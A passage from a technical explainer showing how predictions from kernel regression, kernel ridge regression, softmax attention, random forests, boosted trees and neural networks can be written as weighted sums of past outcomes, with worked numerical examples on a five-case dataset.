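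Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, studied weighted nearest-neighbour estimates with a kernel that rises to infinity at zero distance. Each past case then has all the weight in its own fitted value, so the estimate passes through every past outcome, errors included. They proved that, with a suitable number of neighbours, k, and a smooth true relation, the estimate's error on new cases can still shrink at the best possible rate as data accumulate. Between the past cases, the weight is still spread over several neighbours.

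Analysts usually choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, often with a separate one for each predictor. The bandwidths determine which predictors count towards similarity. A course text, *Kernel regression estimation II*, predicts the petal length of 150 irises from sepal width and species. The bandwidth for species sets how much weight a flower of another species gets, and its cross-validated value is 0.00000016. A flower of another species therefore gets almost no weight, even if its sepal width is the same. Cross-validation makes the weights adaptive, as tuning the penalty does in ridge regression.

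### Local linear regression

Local linear regression reduces the bias by fitting a line around each new case. It multiplies each past case's squared error by its kernel similarity to the new case, finds the line that minimises the total, and takes the line's value at x₀. The next new case gets its own line. To write the weights, let zᵢ = xᵢ − x₀ and let Kᵢ be the kernel value of case i. S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the sums over all past cases of Kᵢ, Kᵢzᵢ and Kᵢzᵢ². For one predictor, the formula that Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) derive in *Local Linear Attention* reduces to

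wᵢ = Kᵢ(S₂ − zᵢS₁) / (S₀S₂ − S₁²)

when there is no penalty on the slope. No outcome appears in it, so with a fixed bandwidth this is another linear smoother. At x₀ = 8 with h = 2 all five weights are positive and the prediction is 18.21. At the left edge of the data, x₀ = 1, one of the weights is clearly negative:

| x | Kernel average | Local linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 0.314 | 0.344 |
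| 3 | 0.216 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.115 | −0.119 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.0001 |
| Prediction at x₀ = 1 | 11.85 | 10.11 |

Every other past case lies to the right of x₀ = 1 and has a higher outcome, so the kernel average is too high. The kernel weights give an average x of 2.09, rather than 1. The local linear weights, like those of ordinary least squares, must sum to one and give an average x exactly equal to x₀. Any positive weight on a case to the right raises that average above 1, and only a negative weight on another case can offset the increase. Here the weights are negative for cases more than S₂/S₁ = 2.03 units away. The case at x = 4 has a weight of −0.119, while the much less similar case at x = 10 has a weight of almost zero, so the size of a negative weight doesn't measure dissimilarity.

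Sidorenko and Riedel (1993), in *Optimal Boundary Kernels and Weightings for Local Polynomial Regression*, prove that the weights in a local polynomial fit of degree m change sign at most m times. The weights in a local linear fit can therefore switch from positive to negative once, as they do here between x = 3 and x = 4.

The correction makes the prediction more variable. At x₀ = 1, the squared weights sum to 0.72 for the local line and 0.28 for the kernel average. Hastie and Loader point out that some of this extra variance at the edge remains however large the sample, but the total error still falls faster with local lines than with kernel averages. If the predictor is evenly spread, eight times as much data cuts the mean squared error at the edge to about 19% of its original value with local lines and 25% with kernel averages. In small samples, either method may predict better. With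 two or three predictors, edge effects can affect much of the data.

Hastie and Loader use the weights to compare methods, but consider them "of little interest by themselves" and advise thinking about the fitted polynomial instead. *Kernel regression estimation II* gives an example that supports their view. It fits local lines to the prices of 27 wine vintages, with bandwidths chosen by cross-validation. The bandwidth for age is about four million, so large that age has no effect on which vintages count as similar. Age still affects the predicted price through the slope of the line, so an analyst who looked only at the kernel similarities would miss its effect.

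### Kernel ridge regression

The ridge weights in the previous section depend on the predictors only through inner products between cases. Kernel ridge regression, one of the models that Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use for their forecasts, replaces each inner product with a kernel value:

w = K₀(K + λI)⁻¹

K₀ is the row of similarities between the new case and each past case, and K is the table of similarities between all pairs of past cases. Some kernels equal the inner product of two cases' expanded lists of predictors. With one predictor, (1 + ab)² equals 1 + 2ab + a²b², which is the inner product of (1, √2a, a²) and (1, √2b, b²). Kernel ridge regression with this kernel is therefore ridge regression on 1, √2x and x². The Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list, but it can be calculated without writing out the list.

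Gaussian process regression gives the same predictions as kernel ridge regression when λ equals the variance of the random errors, as Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernels*. It treats the unknown function as a random draw, with the kernel as the covariance between the function's values at different points, and then conditions on the data. The prediction is the mean of the resulting distribution over functions.

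A kernel average divides every similarity by the same total, so the weights keep the order of the similarities. The inverse in kernel ridge regression corrects for overlap among the past cases, as in ordinary ridge regression, so it can change that order. A new case at x₀ = 7 shows the difference, because it is three units from both x = 4, which has close neighbours, and x = 10, which has none. The table uses the Gaussian kernel with h = 2 and λ = 1, and the kernel ridge weights multiply each outcome's deviation from the mean of 14.

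| x | Outcome minus mean | Similarity | Kernel average weight | Kernel ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.011 | 0.013 | −0.012 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.044 | 0.052 | −0.028 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.161 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.325 | 0.387 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.325 | 0.387 | 0.161 |
| Prediction | | | 16.39 | 15.23 |

In the kernel average, the four cases on the left together have 61% of the weight. In kernel ridge regression, their weights add up to 0.14, less than the 0.16 of the single case at x = 10. The four cases share weight because they resemble one another. The case at x = 3 gets almost no weight because the case at x = 4 provides most of the same information. Two weights are negative, although every similarity is positive.

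The weights in a Gaussian process thus depend on where all the past cases lie, which makes their general form hard to see. *Using the Equivalent Kernel to Understand Gaussian Process Regression* simplifies the problem by treating the data as spread continuously at constant density. The resulting idealised weight function is easier to analyse, but the weights in an actual prediction are uneven because they depend on the particular sample.

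Work in chemistry suggests that correcting for overlap can matter a great deal. In *Improved decision making with similarity based machine learning*, Lemm, von Rudorff and von Lilienfeld (2023) predicted the energies of small organic molecules from the most similar molecules in a pool of about 134,000. With 100 neighbours, kernel ridge regression reached an average error of 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemical accuracy. Plain nearest-neighbour averaging did not improve when it used more than one neighbour. In tests on simple mathematical functions, the two methods did about equally well when the past cases lay on a regular grid, but kernel ridge regression did better when they were scattered at random. This fits the explanation above, since it is unevenly spaced cases that need correcting for overlap.

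### The representer theorem

The sum over residuals in ridge regression is a special case of the representer theorem, which applies to models that minimise prediction error plus a penalty on the function's complexity, over the functions a kernel can generate. The theorem guarantees that the prediction has the form

α₁K(x₀, x₁) + α₂K(x₀, x₂) + … + αₙK(x₀, xₙ)

Each coefficient αᵢ multiplies a similarity, whereas each weight multiplies an outcome. In kernel ridge regression, both sums equal K₀(K + λI)⁻¹y but group the product differently. The weights, K₀(K + λI)⁻¹, depend on the new case but not on the outcomes, while the coefficients, α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, depend on the outcomes and are the same for every new case.

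In the example, the coefficients are −1.94, −0.36, −0.19, 0.99 and 2.99. Both sums give a prediction at x₀ = 7 that is 1.23 above the mean, but they divide the 1.23 differently among the cases. The case at x = 1 adds 0.05 to the weighted sum of outcomes and subtracts 0.02 from the representer sum. Since the coefficients are residuals divided by λ, the 2.99 at x = 10 means the fitted value there is about 3 below the actual outcome of 20. The formula for the weights requires squared error, but the theorem also covers many other measures of error.

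### Softmax attention as a kernel average

Softmax attention in transformers, unlike the restricted module that reproduces least squares, is also a kernel average. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* for queries and keys of length one. Half the squared distance between query q and key k is then 1 − q·k, so the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h, exp(−‖k − q‖²/2h²), equals exp(q·k/h²) times a constant. The constant cancels when the weights are divided by their total, so the weights are the softmax of q·k/h². Replacing softmax with equal weights on a fixed number of best-matching keys gives the nearest-neighbour estimate.

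Transformers normally divide the inner products by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, so the bandwidth is the fourth root of d. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) gives the bandwidth as 1/√d, which would make the weights more concentrated as d grows. That seems to be a mistake, because dividing the same inner products by a larger number brings the scores closer together and evens out the weights.

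Without the condition on length, a long key can get a large weight however far it is from the query. If the x values of the five cases were the keys, a query of 3 would have scores of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 30, and softmax would put practically all the weight on x = 10. Zuo and colleagues note that some transformers normalise queries and keys. They argue that in the others the lengths can act as a bandwidth that varies with the data.

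Unlike the classical kernel average, attention in a transformer averages learned values, which are past outcomes only if someone sets the layer up that way. Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, stress that the Nadaraya-Watson estimate measures distance from the predictors alone, whereas attention learns from the outcomes which differences matter. They applied the idea to ordinary tables of data, using similarity scores to fit a separate regression for each new case. One version scaled each predictor by the size of its ridge coefficient, but a similarity measure taken from a random forest worked substantially better in preliminary experiments.

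## The weights in random forests and boosted trees

A decision tree sorts past cases into final groups, called leaves, through a series of splits, such as whether x is above or below 7. Its prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the past cases in the same leaf. As with nearest neighbours, those cases share the weight equally and all others have a weight of zero. But with nearest neighbours the analyst chooses the measure of similarity, whereas a tree-fitting algorithm looks for splits that separate high outcomes from low ones. The first premise therefore still holds for a tree, but the weights depend on the outcomes.

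### From one tree to a forest

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, which differ because the fitting algorithm introduces some randomness into each. Two trees with one split each are enough to show the arithmetic. The first splits the five cases at x = 7, which separates the case at x = 10 from the other four. The second splits them at x = 2.5, which separates the cases at x = 1 and x = 2 from the rest. For a new case at x = 10, or anywhere else above 7, the weights are:

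| x | Outcome | First tree | Second tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Prediction | | 20 | 16 | 18 |

For a forest of B trees, the general formula is

wᵢ = (1/B) × Σ 1/(size of the new case's leaf)

where the sum runs over the trees in which past case i shares a leaf with the new case. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues credit Lin and Jeon with showing in 2006 that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. Lin and Jeon described forests as nearest-neighbour estimates that adapt their measure of distance to the data.

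Forest weights are never negative and always sum to one, so a forest cannot predict a value outside the range of past outcomes. At x = 100, the two-tree forest still predicts 18, while the least-squares line gives 115.76. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that if current conditions are the opposite of those in a past recession, a linear model can give that recession's outcomes negative weights, whereas a forest gives them weights at or near zero. They note that negative weights can make a forecast less variable by drawing on more cases, but at the risk of assuming that good and bad shocks have equal and opposite effects.

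### Bootstrap samples and out-of-bag predictions

Unlike the two-tree forest, most random forests fit each tree to a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the past cases and is as large as the original dataset. Some cases appear several times in the sample and others not at all, and a case that appears twice counts twice in its leaf's average. Suppose the second tree's sample contains the cases at x = 1, 3 and 4 once and the case at x = 10 twice, and the split stays at 2.5. The right leaf now averages 13, 15, 20 and 20, which gives 17. The cases at x = 3, 4 and 10 therefore have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Ignoring the repetition would give each a weight of 1/3 and a prediction of 16.

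The case at x = 2 is missing from this sample, so it is "out-of-bag" for this tree. In a large dataset, each case is out-of-bag for about 37% of the trees. Averaging only those trees gives the case's out-of-bag prediction, which analysts use to estimate how well the forest predicts new cases. A past case therefore has two sets of weights, one for its ordinary fitted value, which uses all the trees, and one for its out-of-bag prediction, which uses only the trees fitted without it. In the second set, the case's own outcome has a weight of zero. For a new case, which no tree has used, the weights come from all the trees.

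Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, derived the out-of-bag weights and called them RF-GAP proximities. A forest proximity is a measure of how similar two cases are, based on how often they share a leaf. The RF-GAP proximity of case j to case i is

(1/|Sᵢ|) × Σ cⱼ(t)/mᵢ(t)

Here the sum runs over Sᵢ, the set of trees for which case i is out-of-bag. In tree t, mᵢ(t) is the number of cases averaged in case i's leaf, counting repeats, and cⱼ(t) is the number of times case j appears among them, which is zero if j is in a different leaf. The exact sum needs the repeats. The formula that Rhodes and colleagues printed counts each case only once, but *Supervised Similarity for High-Yield Corporate Bonds with Quantum Cognition Machine Learning* (2025) gives it with the repeats. To prove that these weights reproduce the out-of-bag prediction,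 we only need to change the order of addition. Averaging outcomes within leaves and then across trees gives the same total as adding up each case's share across trees and then multiplying by its outcome. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) also uses this kind of weight for new cases.

Older proximities, used as weights, do not reproduce the forest's predictions. Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, defined the proximity of two cases as the share of trees that put them in the same leaf. In the two-tree forest, a new case at x = 8 has a proximity of 1 to the case at x = 10 and 0.5 to the cases at x = 3 and x = 4. Dividing these by their total gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a prediction of 17, whereas the forest predicts 18. The predictions differ because Breiman's definition ignores leaf size, so a past case that shares a leaf with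 the new case counts the same whether it is the only past case there or one of three.

Breiman's definition also uses every tree, whether or not it was fitted to the cases being compared. The trees often separate past cases with different outcomes because they were fitted to those cases, which makes the forest look more accurate than it is. A later version avoids this by using only trees for which both cases are out-of-bag, but it leaves out the cases whose outcomes the leaf averaged, so it doesn't reproduce the prediction either.

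Rhodes and colleagues compared these definitions on 19 datasets. They used each set of proximities to predict categories by weighted vote and compared the error rates with the forest's. On the past cases, the RF-GAP error rate was never more than 0.8 percentage points from the forest's out-of-bag error rate, and on new cases it matched the forest's error rate exactly on 18 of the 19 datasets. They attribute the remaining differences to random tie-breaking. The gap on past cases was much larger with Breiman's proximities. The gap was 14.5 percentage points on a dataset of sonar signals, where the forest's out-of-bag error rate was 16.9%.

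*Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (Aumon, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute all the weights without comparing every pair of cases in every tree. Only pairs that share a leaf can have a weight above zero. The method records which leaf each case reaches in each tree, in a table that is mostly zeros, and multiplies two such tables to get the exact weights. Under standard settings, time and memory grow almost in proportion to the number of cases, and the method handles hundreds of thousands of cases on an ordinary processor.

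### Why forests average over more cases for new inputs

The weights also help explain why a forest predicts better than a single tree. Curth and colleagues start with trees grown without bootstrap sampling until each leaf contains a single past case. Each past case then has a weight of one in its own fitted value, in every tree and therefore in the forest. For a new case, each tree predicts the outcome of a single past case, but that past case may differ from tree to tree.

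For example, suppose there are two predictors, and one past case has the values (0, 0) and another has (1, 1). Splitting on either predictor separates them equally well, so the algorithm chooses at random. For a new case at (1, 0), a tree that splits on the first predictor returns the outcome of the case at (1, 1), and a tree that splits on the second returns the outcome of the case at (0, 0). A forest with one tree of each kind gives each outcome a weight of 0.5. The forest's prediction therefore has one effective neighbour for each past case and two for the new one.

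Curth and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data with 500 past cases and five predictors. The effective number of neighbours stayed at one for past cases, but rose for new cases as the researchers added trees or made the choice of splits more random. It also rose when they moved the new cases further from the past ones without refitting the forest. The difference between new and past cases persisted in forests with bootstrap sampling or shallower trees, but shrank quickly as the trees became shallower.

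The extra averaging improved predictions. When outcomes are noisy, averaging helps by cancelling some of the errors. Forests also beat single trees on new cases when the simulated outcomes contained no noise. Curth and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of predictions a forest can make. A forest can predict values between past outcomes, whereas a fully grown tree can only repeat one of them. Too much randomness in the splits made predictions worse in the simulation, but not in their tests on two real regression datasets.

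An analyst who wants to understand a forecast should therefore look at the weights for that forecast, since the weights for predictions of past cases may be far more concentrated. Evenly spread weights can arise because many past cases closely resemble the new one, or because the new case is far from all of them and different trees match it to different cases.

### Boosted trees

Boosting also combines many trees, but it fits them one after another. With squared-error loss, it starts by predicting the average outcome for every case. It then fits a tree to the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the current predictions. It multiplies the tree's leaf averages by a learning rate, usually well below one, and adds the results to the current predictions. It then fits the next tree to the remaining residuals.

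Using the same two trees with a learning rate of 1, the predictions for the five cases develop as follows:

| x | Outcome | Start | After first tree | Residual | After second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 12.5 | −0.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 0 | 21 |

The first tree fitted the outcome at x = 10 exactly, but the second tree puts that case in a leaf with the cases at x = 3 and x = 4. The average residual in that leaf is 1, so the prediction at x = 10 rises from 20 to 21.

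Because the leaves now average residuals, the weights on the outcomes are harder to find. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, derive them with a matrix for each tree. The matrix Wₜ replaces every value in a list with the average over its leaf in tree t. For the second tree, the row for x = 10 is (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Another matrix, Kₜ, holds the weights after t trees, with one row for each prediction. At the start every prediction is the mean of the n past outcomes, so every entry of K₀ is 1/n. If ŷₜ is the list of predictions after t trees and λ is now the learning rate, each boosting step is

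ŷₜ = ŷₜ₋₁ + λWₜ(y − ŷₜ₋₁)

If the earlier predictions are a weighted sum of the outcomes, ŷₜ₋₁ = Kₜ₋₁y, then substituting this into the step gives

ŷₜ = [Kₜ₋₁ + λWₜ(I − Kₜ₋₁)]y

The new predictions are also a weighted sum, and the expression in square brackets contains the new weights:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + λWₜ(I − Kₜ₋₁)

Because the starting predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, the predictions after any number of trees are too. The matrix I − Kₜ₋₁ contains the weights that produce the residuals. Each tree averages those weights within its leaves, scales the result by the learning rate, and adds it to Kₜ₋₁.

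In the example, the weights for x = 10 after the first tree are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The second tree adds the average of three rows of residual weights:

| Residual at | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| x = 4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| x = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The final weights for x = 10 are −1/6, −1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1. Multiplied by the outcomes, they give 21, as before.

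The table also shows where the negative weights come from. The residual at x = 3 is that case's outcome minus the average of the first four outcomes. If the outcome at x = 1 were 1 higher, that average would rise by 0.25, and the residuals at x = 3 and x = 4 would both fall by 0.25. The average residual in the second tree's leaf would fall by 0.5/3, or 1/6, and so would the prediction at x = 10. A forest has no negative weights because its trees average the outcomes themselves. Because boosted weights can be negative, Aumon and colleagues regard them as scores for each case's effect on the prediction, not as proximities in the usual sense.

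The weights also depend on the order of the trees and the learning rate. If the second tree comes first, the prediction at x = 10 is 20 and the case at x = 10 has all the weight. With the original order and a learning rate of 0.5, the weights are 0.008, 0.008, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.633, and the prediction is 17.75. None of these is negative, but practical models combine small learning rates with a hundred or more trees, and their weights can still be negative.

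Boosted weights sum to one when boosting starts from the mean. If all the outcomes were equal, the mean would fit them perfectly, and later trees would add nothing. Curth and colleagues describe a version that starts from zero. After T trees with learning rate λ, its weights sum to 1 − (1 − λ)ᵀ. When λ is 0.05, the total is 0.64 after 20 trees and 0.99 after 100.

Geertsema and Lu also show that when every tree uses all the cases, each past case's weights sum to one across the fitted values. They interpret this as equal total influence for every case. But the equality applies only to the fitted values, so a case can still have a very large or small weight in a forecast. Large weights of opposite sign can also cancel in the totals. The case at x = 1 has weights of 1/2, 1/2, 1/12, 1/12 and −1/6 in the five fitted values.

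### Cost, conditions and a check

The full matrix K has one entry for every pair of past cases, so with a million cases it would take up 8 terabytes. To explain one prediction, an analyst needs only one row of weights, which Geertsema and Lu compute by working backwards from the last tree to the first.

A new case at x = 8 falls in the same leaves as x = 10. In the second tree, it shares its leaf with the cases at x = 3, 4 and 10, so the running weights are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Because the second tree was fitted to the first tree's residuals, we next subtract the averages of these weights within the first tree's leaves. Those averages are 1/6 for the first four cases and 1/3 for the last, so the weights become −1/6, −1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. In the first tree, the new case shares its leaf only with the case at x = 10, so we add 1 to that case's weight. The final weights are −1/6, −1/6, 1/6,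 1/6 and 1, the same as before. If they did not sum to one, we would divide the difference equally among all the cases to account for the starting mean.

The computation needed to find the weights for each prediction is proportional to the number of cases times the number of trees. With 100 trees and 10,000 cases, Geertsema and Lu computed the full matrix of weights in 66 seconds and the weights for 10 predictions in 0.08 seconds. With 10 million cases, computing exact weights for 10 predictions took 121 seconds on a computer with a 24-core processor and 192 gigabytes of memory.

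The method has three main conditions:

- **Squared-error loss.** With this loss, the residuals are outcomes minus predictions. Absolute-error, Huber and quantile losses transform the residuals in ways that no fixed set of weights can reproduce, and the log-loss that boosted classifiers normally use also breaks the exact sum.
- **No L1 penalty on the leaf values.** An L1 penalty pulls each leaf's value towards zero and sets small values to exactly zero, which is not a linear operation. An L2 penalty is compatible with the method, because it only divides each leaf's total by a larger number. The weights change but still sum to one if boosting starts from the mean.
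- **Known row sampling.** Some models fit each tree to a random subset of the cases. The weighted sum is still exact, but computing it requires knowing which cases each tree used. LightGBM, the boosting software in Geertsema and Lu's experiments, does not provide this information, so their code requires row sampling to be switched off.

One way to check such weights is to multiply them by the outcomes and add up the results, which should reproduce the model's prediction. If it doesn't, the calculation may have overlooked repeated cases in a bootstrap sample, row sampling, a penalty or a different starting value. The check should cover many predictions, because wrong weights can match a single prediction by chance. A stricter test is to replace the outcomes with arbitrary numbers, keep every case in its leaves, and recalculate the leaf values. Correct weights will also reproduce the new predictions.

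### When the outcomes also choose the splits

Even weights that pass the stricter test capture only part of how the outcomes affect the prediction. The test holds the leaves constant, but in an ordinary tree the outcomes also determine the leaves. Tree weights are therefore adaptive, and reading them as effects on the prediction requires treating the tree's structure as fixed.

If the first tree is refitted after the outcome of a case with zero weight rises by 1, its prediction for a new case at x = 8 can fall by 2. The original tree splits the five cases at x = 7, which gives the lowest sum of squared errors of any single split, 13. The next best split, between x = 3 and x = 4, gives 17.2. The tree predicts 20 for the new case and gives the case at x = 4 zero weight. If the outcome at x = 4 were 16 instead of 15, the sum of squared errors would rise to 18.75 for the split at x = 7 and fall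 to 12.7 for the split between x = 3 and x = 4, so a refitted tree would use the latter. The new case would then share a leaf with the cases at x = 4 and x = 10, and its prediction would be the average of 16 and 20, or 18.

The weighted sum gives exactly 20 before the change and 18 after it, but the weights themselves changed. Geertsema and Lu define each AXIL weight as the effect of an outcome with the tree structure held fixed. They distinguish this from the effect of refitting the model, although they also tested the weights by removing cases and refitting. In a large forest, a change that moves the split in one tree may leave most other trees unchanged, so a single outcome usually has a less abrupt effect than in this example.

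Trees whose splits ignore the outcomes avoid the problem. Some forests choose their splits completely at random, and Curth and colleagues point out that these are linear smoothers. But such forests don't use the outcomes to learn which predictors matter, which is the main advantage of trees.

Susan Athey, Stefan Wager and other researchers developed honest forests mainly to estimate the effects of treatments. An honest tree uses the outcomes of one group of cases to choose its splits and the outcomes of a separate group to calculate its leaf averages. Suppose it uses the cases at x = 2, 3 and 4 to choose the split, and the cases at x = 1 and x = 10 for the averages. The best split is between x = 3 and x = 4, so a new case at x = 8 gets the outcome at x = 10, which is 20. Changing that outcome cannot move the split, so its weight of 1 is its full effect on the prediction. Since the averaged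 outcomes don't affect the splits, an honest tree also avoids grouping cases because of chance errors in those outcomes. However, dividing the cases leaves fewer for each task.

Even in an honest tree, the outcomes used to choose the split affect the prediction. The cases at x = 2, 3 and 4 have weights of zero in this tree, but different outcomes there could have moved the split. Honest forests usually divide the cases differently for each tree, so a case whose outcome is averaged in one tree is used to choose splits in another. Its weight in the whole forest therefore depends partly on its own outcome. The weights are independent of the averaged outcomes only if every tree uses the same division.

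Adaptive weights also affect estimates of uncertainty. The variance formula for linear smoothers is based on the sum of the squared weights. Curth and colleagues tested it on forests by repeatedly drawing new outcomes for the same past cases and refitting the forests. The formula substantially underestimated how much the predictions for new cases varied.

To find out why, they built forests whose splits came from randomly shuffled outcomes, so that the real outcomes affected only the leaf averages. The formula underestimated the variance even more when they drew new random splits for each refit, but it worked well when they kept the same splits throughout. The missing variance therefore came mainly from randomness in how the algorithm builds the trees. Using the real outcomes to choose the splits partly offset this randomness, because it made some trees more likely than others. A standard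 error that treats a forest's weights as fixed will usually be too small, even though the weights reproduce the prediction exactly.

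## Neural networks and classifiers: where the exact sum fails

The weights for boosted trees exist because every step adds, subtracts, averages or rescales the outcomes. For any model, fixed weights reproduce a prediction for every possible set of outcomes only if, with the structure held constant, the prediction is linear in the outcomes. This is guaranteed when every step from the outcomes to the prediction is linear. A step is linear if adding two sets of outcomes adds their results and doubling the outcomes doubles the result. Averages are linear, but logarithms, medians and thresholds are not. For boosting, Geertsema and Lu require the starting prediction and every later residual and leaf value to be linear in the outcomes. A single nonlinear step usually rules out fixed weights, because later steps would have to cancel the nonlinearity exactly.

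### Classifiers

A classifier predicts which category a case belongs to. With two categories, we can code the outcome as 0 or 1 and predict the probability of a 1. Suppose we code each outcome in the five-case example as 1 if it is above the mean of 14 and 0 otherwise. The outcomes are then 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.

A classification tree predicts the share of 1s in a leaf. That share is an average, so the weights are the same as in a regression tree. For a new case at x = 8, the two-tree forest has weights of 0, 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which give a probability of 5/6. With more than two categories, the same weights apply to a separate 0-or-1 outcome for each category.

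In some forests, each tree votes for the most common category in its leaf, and the forest reports the share of votes. Voting involves a threshold, so these forests fail the test. Both trees vote for 1 here. Changing the outcome at x = 3 from 0 to 1 leaves both votes the same, but changing the outcome at x = 4 from 1 to 0 switches the second tree's vote and lowers the probability from 1 to 0.5. In the averaging forest, either change would move the probability by 1/6.

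Boosted classifiers usually minimise log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct category. They add up trees on the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert the total to a probability at the end. Even the starting prediction, the log-odds of the mean outcome, can't be written as a sum of the outcomes with fixed weights. It depends only on how many 1s there are, so any fixed weights would have to be the same for all five cases. But each weight would have to be log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 when there is a single 1, and 1.39/4 = 0.35 when there are four.

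Adding a constant to the weighted sum doesn't help, because increasing the number of 1s from one to two raises the log-odds by 0.98, but increasing it from two to three raises them by 0.81. Geertsema and Lu prove that no fixed weights can give the starting log-odds whenever there are at least three cases and both categories occur. Boosting the same two trees with squared-error loss would keep the exact sum, but it would predict a probability of 7/6 at x = 10.

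### Contributions to a probability

Logistic regression also works on the log-odds scale, and no formula separates its outcomes from its predictors. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore calculate contributions for logistic models without using weights. They fit the model in the form given by the representer theorem, in which the terms add up to the log-odds.

If we convert the contributions from log-odds to probabilities, their sizes depend on the order in which we add them. Suppose a recession forecast starts at a probability of 0.5, or log-odds of 0. Quarter A adds 2 to the log-odds and quarter B subtracts 1.

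| Order | Effect of A on the probability | Effect of B on the probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +0.38 | −0.15 | 0.73 |
| B, then A | +0.46 | −0.23 | 0.73 |

The log-odds contributions are 2 and −1 in either order, but their effects on the probability depend on the order. This is because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is steepest at 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1. At probability p, a small change in the log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times that amount. If an analyst adds the quarters in chronological order, the share of a quarter in the 1970s depends on the quarters before it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues still chart probabilities because people discuss recession risk that way, and they found the distortion tolerable.

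### A network's last layer as a ridge regression

A neural network passes the predictors through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function to the totals to produce hidden features. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a network for regression, the last layer usually just multiplies the final hidden features by parameters and adds up the products.

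Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use this last step to obtain weights. After training the network, they record the final hidden features for every past case and for the new one. They then run a ridge regression of the outcomes on those features, choosing the penalty λ that brings the regression's predictions for new cases closest to the network's. The ridge formula gives the weights, with the hidden features in place of the original predictors. The method works for any network with a linear last layer, including a transformer.

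If training ran until the squared error reached its minimum, the last layer would be a least-squares regression on the hidden features. Forecasters usually stop earlier to avoid overfitting. In linear models, stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, which is why a ridge regression with a suitable λ can match the network closely. The three economists report that replication accuracy is always above 99%, usually with a small λ, and that finding λ takes less than two seconds. Their network has three hidden layers with 400 features each. They train it 30 times and average the weights as well as the forecasts.

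The 99% refers to predictions, and different weights can give the same prediction for a given set of outcomes. Forecasters could make the sum exact by using the ridge regression as the last layer. The economists leave open whether such a model would forecast equally well.

### Why the whole network has no fixed weights

A tiny network shows what changes when the outcomes also train the hidden layer. It has one hidden feature, ux, and predicts v times that feature. (ReLU makes no difference as long as ux is positive.) There is one past case, with x = 1 and outcome y. Both parameters start at 1, so the initial prediction is 1. One training step with a learning rate of 0.2 adds 0.2(y − 1) to each parameter, which makes both equal to 0.8 + 0.2y. The prediction at x = 1 is now

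uv = (0.8 + 0.2y)²

For outcomes of 1, 2 and 3, the predictions are 1, 1.44 and 1.96. Raising the outcome from 1 to 2 adds 0.44, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 0.52, so no single weight fits both changes. If training changed only v, the prediction would be 0.8 + 0.2y and the weight would be 0.2 for every outcome. The squared term appears because the outcome changes two parameters that multiply each other.

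Geertsema and Lu prove a general version for what they call ordinary neural networks, trained by gradient descent on squared error. They assume that changing an outcome changes the hidden layers at the first training step, and that this change then passes through a curved function or, as in the example, a product of parameters from different layers. They also assume that later training does not cancel the resulting nonlinearity. This last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so they show how the nonlinearity arises but not that it always survives. It can disappear from the fitted values if the network reproduces every past outcome, because each fitted value is then that case's own outcome with a weight of 1. The network's predictions for new cases still need not be linear.

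The impossibility proof doesn't contradict the last-layer method, because it concerns retraining the whole network with different outcomes. Geertsema and Lu explicitly exempt models that hold the hidden features fixed and fit only a linear last layer by least squares or ridge regression. The economists' weights are valid for that restricted problem.

In the tiny network, the restriction has a large effect. With an outcome of 2, the trained hidden feature is 1.2 and the prediction is 1.44. A ridge regression on that feature gives the past case a weight of 1.44/(1.44 + λ). Setting λ to 0.56 makes the weight 0.72 and reproduces the network's prediction, since 0.72 × 2 = 1.44. But if the outcome were 3, the ridge regression would predict 2.16, while the retrained network would predict 1.96.

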